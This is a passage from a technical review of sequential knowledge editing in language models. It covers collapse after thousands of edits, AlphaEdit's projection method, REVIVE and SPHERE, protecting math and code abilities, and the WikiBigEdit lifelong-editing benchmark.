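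*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* described two phases of decline. At first, the model gradually forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses almost everything, including the ability to accept new edits. The paper called for testing models on both earlier edits and general tasks.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit Llama-3 (8B) in batches of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell quickly after about 1,000 edits, and had almost completely collapsed by 2,000.

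RECT, the remedy that the first of the 2024 papers proposed, didn't solve the problem either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GLUE scores were close to zero after 3,000 edits with RECT.

### AlphaEdit's guarantee

AlphaEdit is an attempt to prevent this kind of damage mathematically. It collects the keys of many facts that should stay the same in a matrix K₀ and constructs a projection P for which PK₀ = 0. It then adds ΔP to the weight matrix W instead of the unrestricted change Δ:

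(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

The edited matrix returns the same value as before for every key in the sample, however large Δ is. A separate penalty protects the facts added by earlier edits.

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate in practice because the method also uses directions in which those keys are close to zero rather than exactly zero. The number of available directions is fixed, so a long sequence of edits has to share them.

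Fang and colleagues reported an efficacy of 98.9% after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 (8B), and Suresh and Hariharan measured 99.3% in their reproduction. Both teams calculated efficacy by comparing probabilities. Specificity fell from 89.5% to 67.9% in the original experiment and to 69.0% in the reproduction, so the projection didn't protect all neighbouring facts.

Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. These are the efficacy scores in percent:

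| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models rank the two answers about as well as random guessing would. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may run out of free directions around this point. But that doesn't explain how GPT-J could recover almost fully after another 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery is real.

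Independent results support the reproduction's scores at 10,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues report generalization of 86.8% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J and 56.9% on Llama-3, close to the reproduction's 89.7% and 60.8%. For these two models, the measurements at 5,000 edits therefore look more doubtful than the recovery at 10,000, so 5,000 is a weak estimate of AlphaEdit's limit.

The evidence of damage to Llama-3's general abilities is stronger. In the reproduction, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell over 10,000 edits from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on MMLU, and from over 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ. Random answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions would score far above 0.1, so the model had probably stopped giving recognizable answers or was almost always answering "no". Zhang and colleagues also found that GLUE scores collapsed completely after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

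The damage can extend to safety. XSTest tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama-3's score was stable up to about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, models generated incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their efficacy, generalization and specificity matched the original paper's. A fault in the code was partly responsible, since the unedited models also generated incoherent text. A different generation function appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they couldn't determine whether the edits or the code caused the remaining problem. A complete breakdown in text generation seems unlikely at this scale, because AlphaEdit still reached 70.1% in Ikram and colleagues' free-generation test after 3,000 zsRE edits.

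AlphaEdit's results also vary across newer models. Its efficacy after 2,000 CounterFact edits is 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 48.9% on Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the designs of the last two models violate AlphaEdit's assumptions. For Phi-3, the evaluation may be flawed, because even the unedited model ranks the false answer above the true one in 46.4% of cases.

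### Editors that claim to survive 10,000 edits

Two newer methods, REVIVE and SPHERE, can be added to existing editors such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit protects a sample of facts, whereas these methods protect the strongest directions in the weight matrix itself. REVIVE, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, breaks the original matrix into simple components:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each component turns an input direction vᵢ into an output direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. REVIVE removes any part of an edit that involves one of the strongest input or output directions, because these directions carry much of the model's general ability. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama-3's matrices from only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its original GLUE performance.

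SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, similarly weakens changes along the main directions of the weights. The table shows results for both methods on Llama-3 (8B), in percent. The REVIVE experiments use each dataset's usual scoring rule, while the SPHERE experiments use average top-1 accuracy for both datasets.

| Editor | Number of edits | zsRE efficacy | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact specificity |
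|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (REVIVE experiments) | 0 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 0.1 | 62.3 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 83.5 | 95.6 | 62.2 |
| None (SPHERE experiments) | 0 | 35.4 | 0.5 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 15,000 | 86.6 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit with SPHERE | 15,000 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 5.0 |

Models edited with MEMIT score 62.3% on CounterFact and 0.1% on zsRE, but they are equally broken. The CounterFact metric compares probabilities, and random ranking passes about half of the comparisons, while the zsRE metric checks for matching tokens, and a broken model matches almost none. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues call zsRE the more challenging dataset. In the SPHERE experiments, which use top-1 accuracy for both datasets, AlphaEdit scores much lower on CounterFact than on zsRE, with or without SPHERE.

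Both methods clearly help, but the edits still do harm. With REVIVE, MEMIT's neighbourhood score is still 28 points below the unedited model's. With SPHERE, just over half of the CounterFact edits pass, and top-1 accuracy on the neighbourhood prompts falls from 18.1% to 5.0%. The number of edits SPHERE can handle also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 (7B), the researchers stopped at 5,000 edits because every editor did worse than the unedited model beyond that point.

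The results for general abilities are better. Llama-3 kept an average of 86.3% of its GLUE performance after 10,000 edits with REVIVE. After 15,000 edits with SPHERE, it kept its original performance on GSM8K, BoolQ and two other tests, while its scores with competing editors approached zero.

Neither paper reports whether the model gives the new answers in free generation. They use generated text to measure fluency and consistency. SPHERE's zsRE baseline of 35.4% suggests that accuracy was scored as a token match ratio under teacher forcing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested REVIVE with newer evaluation protocols. The free-generation results for LocFT-BF and CrispEdit described earlier come from 3,000 edits, so they don't show whether edits still work after 10,000 or more.

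### Which abilities disappear first

Kwon and colleagues found that mathematics and programming abilities decline much sooner than general language ability. They attribute this to the text that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to estimate what to protect. That text usually comes from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code.

They tested this explanation by making 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-Instruct with two samples of text. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of the model's own training data raised the GSM8K score from 35.2% to 48.5% and a programming score from 14.0% to 23.8%. The HellaSwag score hardly changed, at 77.6% and 77.4%, so testing only HellaSwag would not reveal the difference. Using the training data also lowered generalization from 44.3% to 38.6%.

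The training data of most models isn't public, so the Moir method uses text that the model generates from a random first token. In the most favourable example reported, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with Moir and 10.9% with Wikipedia text after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batch mode. On OLMo-2, a combined measure of preserved abilities fell from 0.91 after 1,000 edits to 0.16 after 5,000, even with Moir.

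### Half a million changes from Wikidata

CounterFact and zsRE are too small to test years of updates, and CounterFact's edits are invented. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* with WikiBigEdit, a dataset of 506,035 question-answer pairs. They compared successive versions of Wikidata from February to July 2024, extracted new and changed facts, and used a language model to turn them into questions. An automated process can add later changes to the dataset.

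The dataset has eight time intervals, each with 26,790 to 121,754 questions. Besides the edit questions, it contains rephrasings, versions in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective, two-step questions, and questions about similar facts that the edits should not change. The researchers test the model on each new interval and retest it on the earlier ones to measure learning and forgetting separately.

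Some changes to Wikidata don't reflect a recent change in the world. One question is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám. He lived about 900 years ago, so an editor had presumably just added an old fact. Such questions are still useful because models often can't answer them. Five unedited models failed on 82% of the questions on average.

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits. LoRA fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 questions and then declined. Merging the LoRA weights after each interval gave worse results at first but better ones in the long run, with little forgetting.

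Retrieval did best overall. It stores the new questions and answers outside the model and adds the two closest matches to each prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the edit questions because the system can look up the same question. It still reached 78.6% on the rephrasings and 66.2% on the questions in character. Two-step questions remained difficult because the system found both necessary facts in only 10% of cases.

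The comparison could have been more favourable to the editing methods. LoRA trained for ten passes over each interval's questions, whereas ROME can make only one edit at a time. Thede and colleagues also didn't test AlphaEdit or the newer methods designed for long sequences of edits. Their code builds on EasyEdit, which still used teacher forcing in February 2025, so the reported accuracies may be higher than they would be with free generation.
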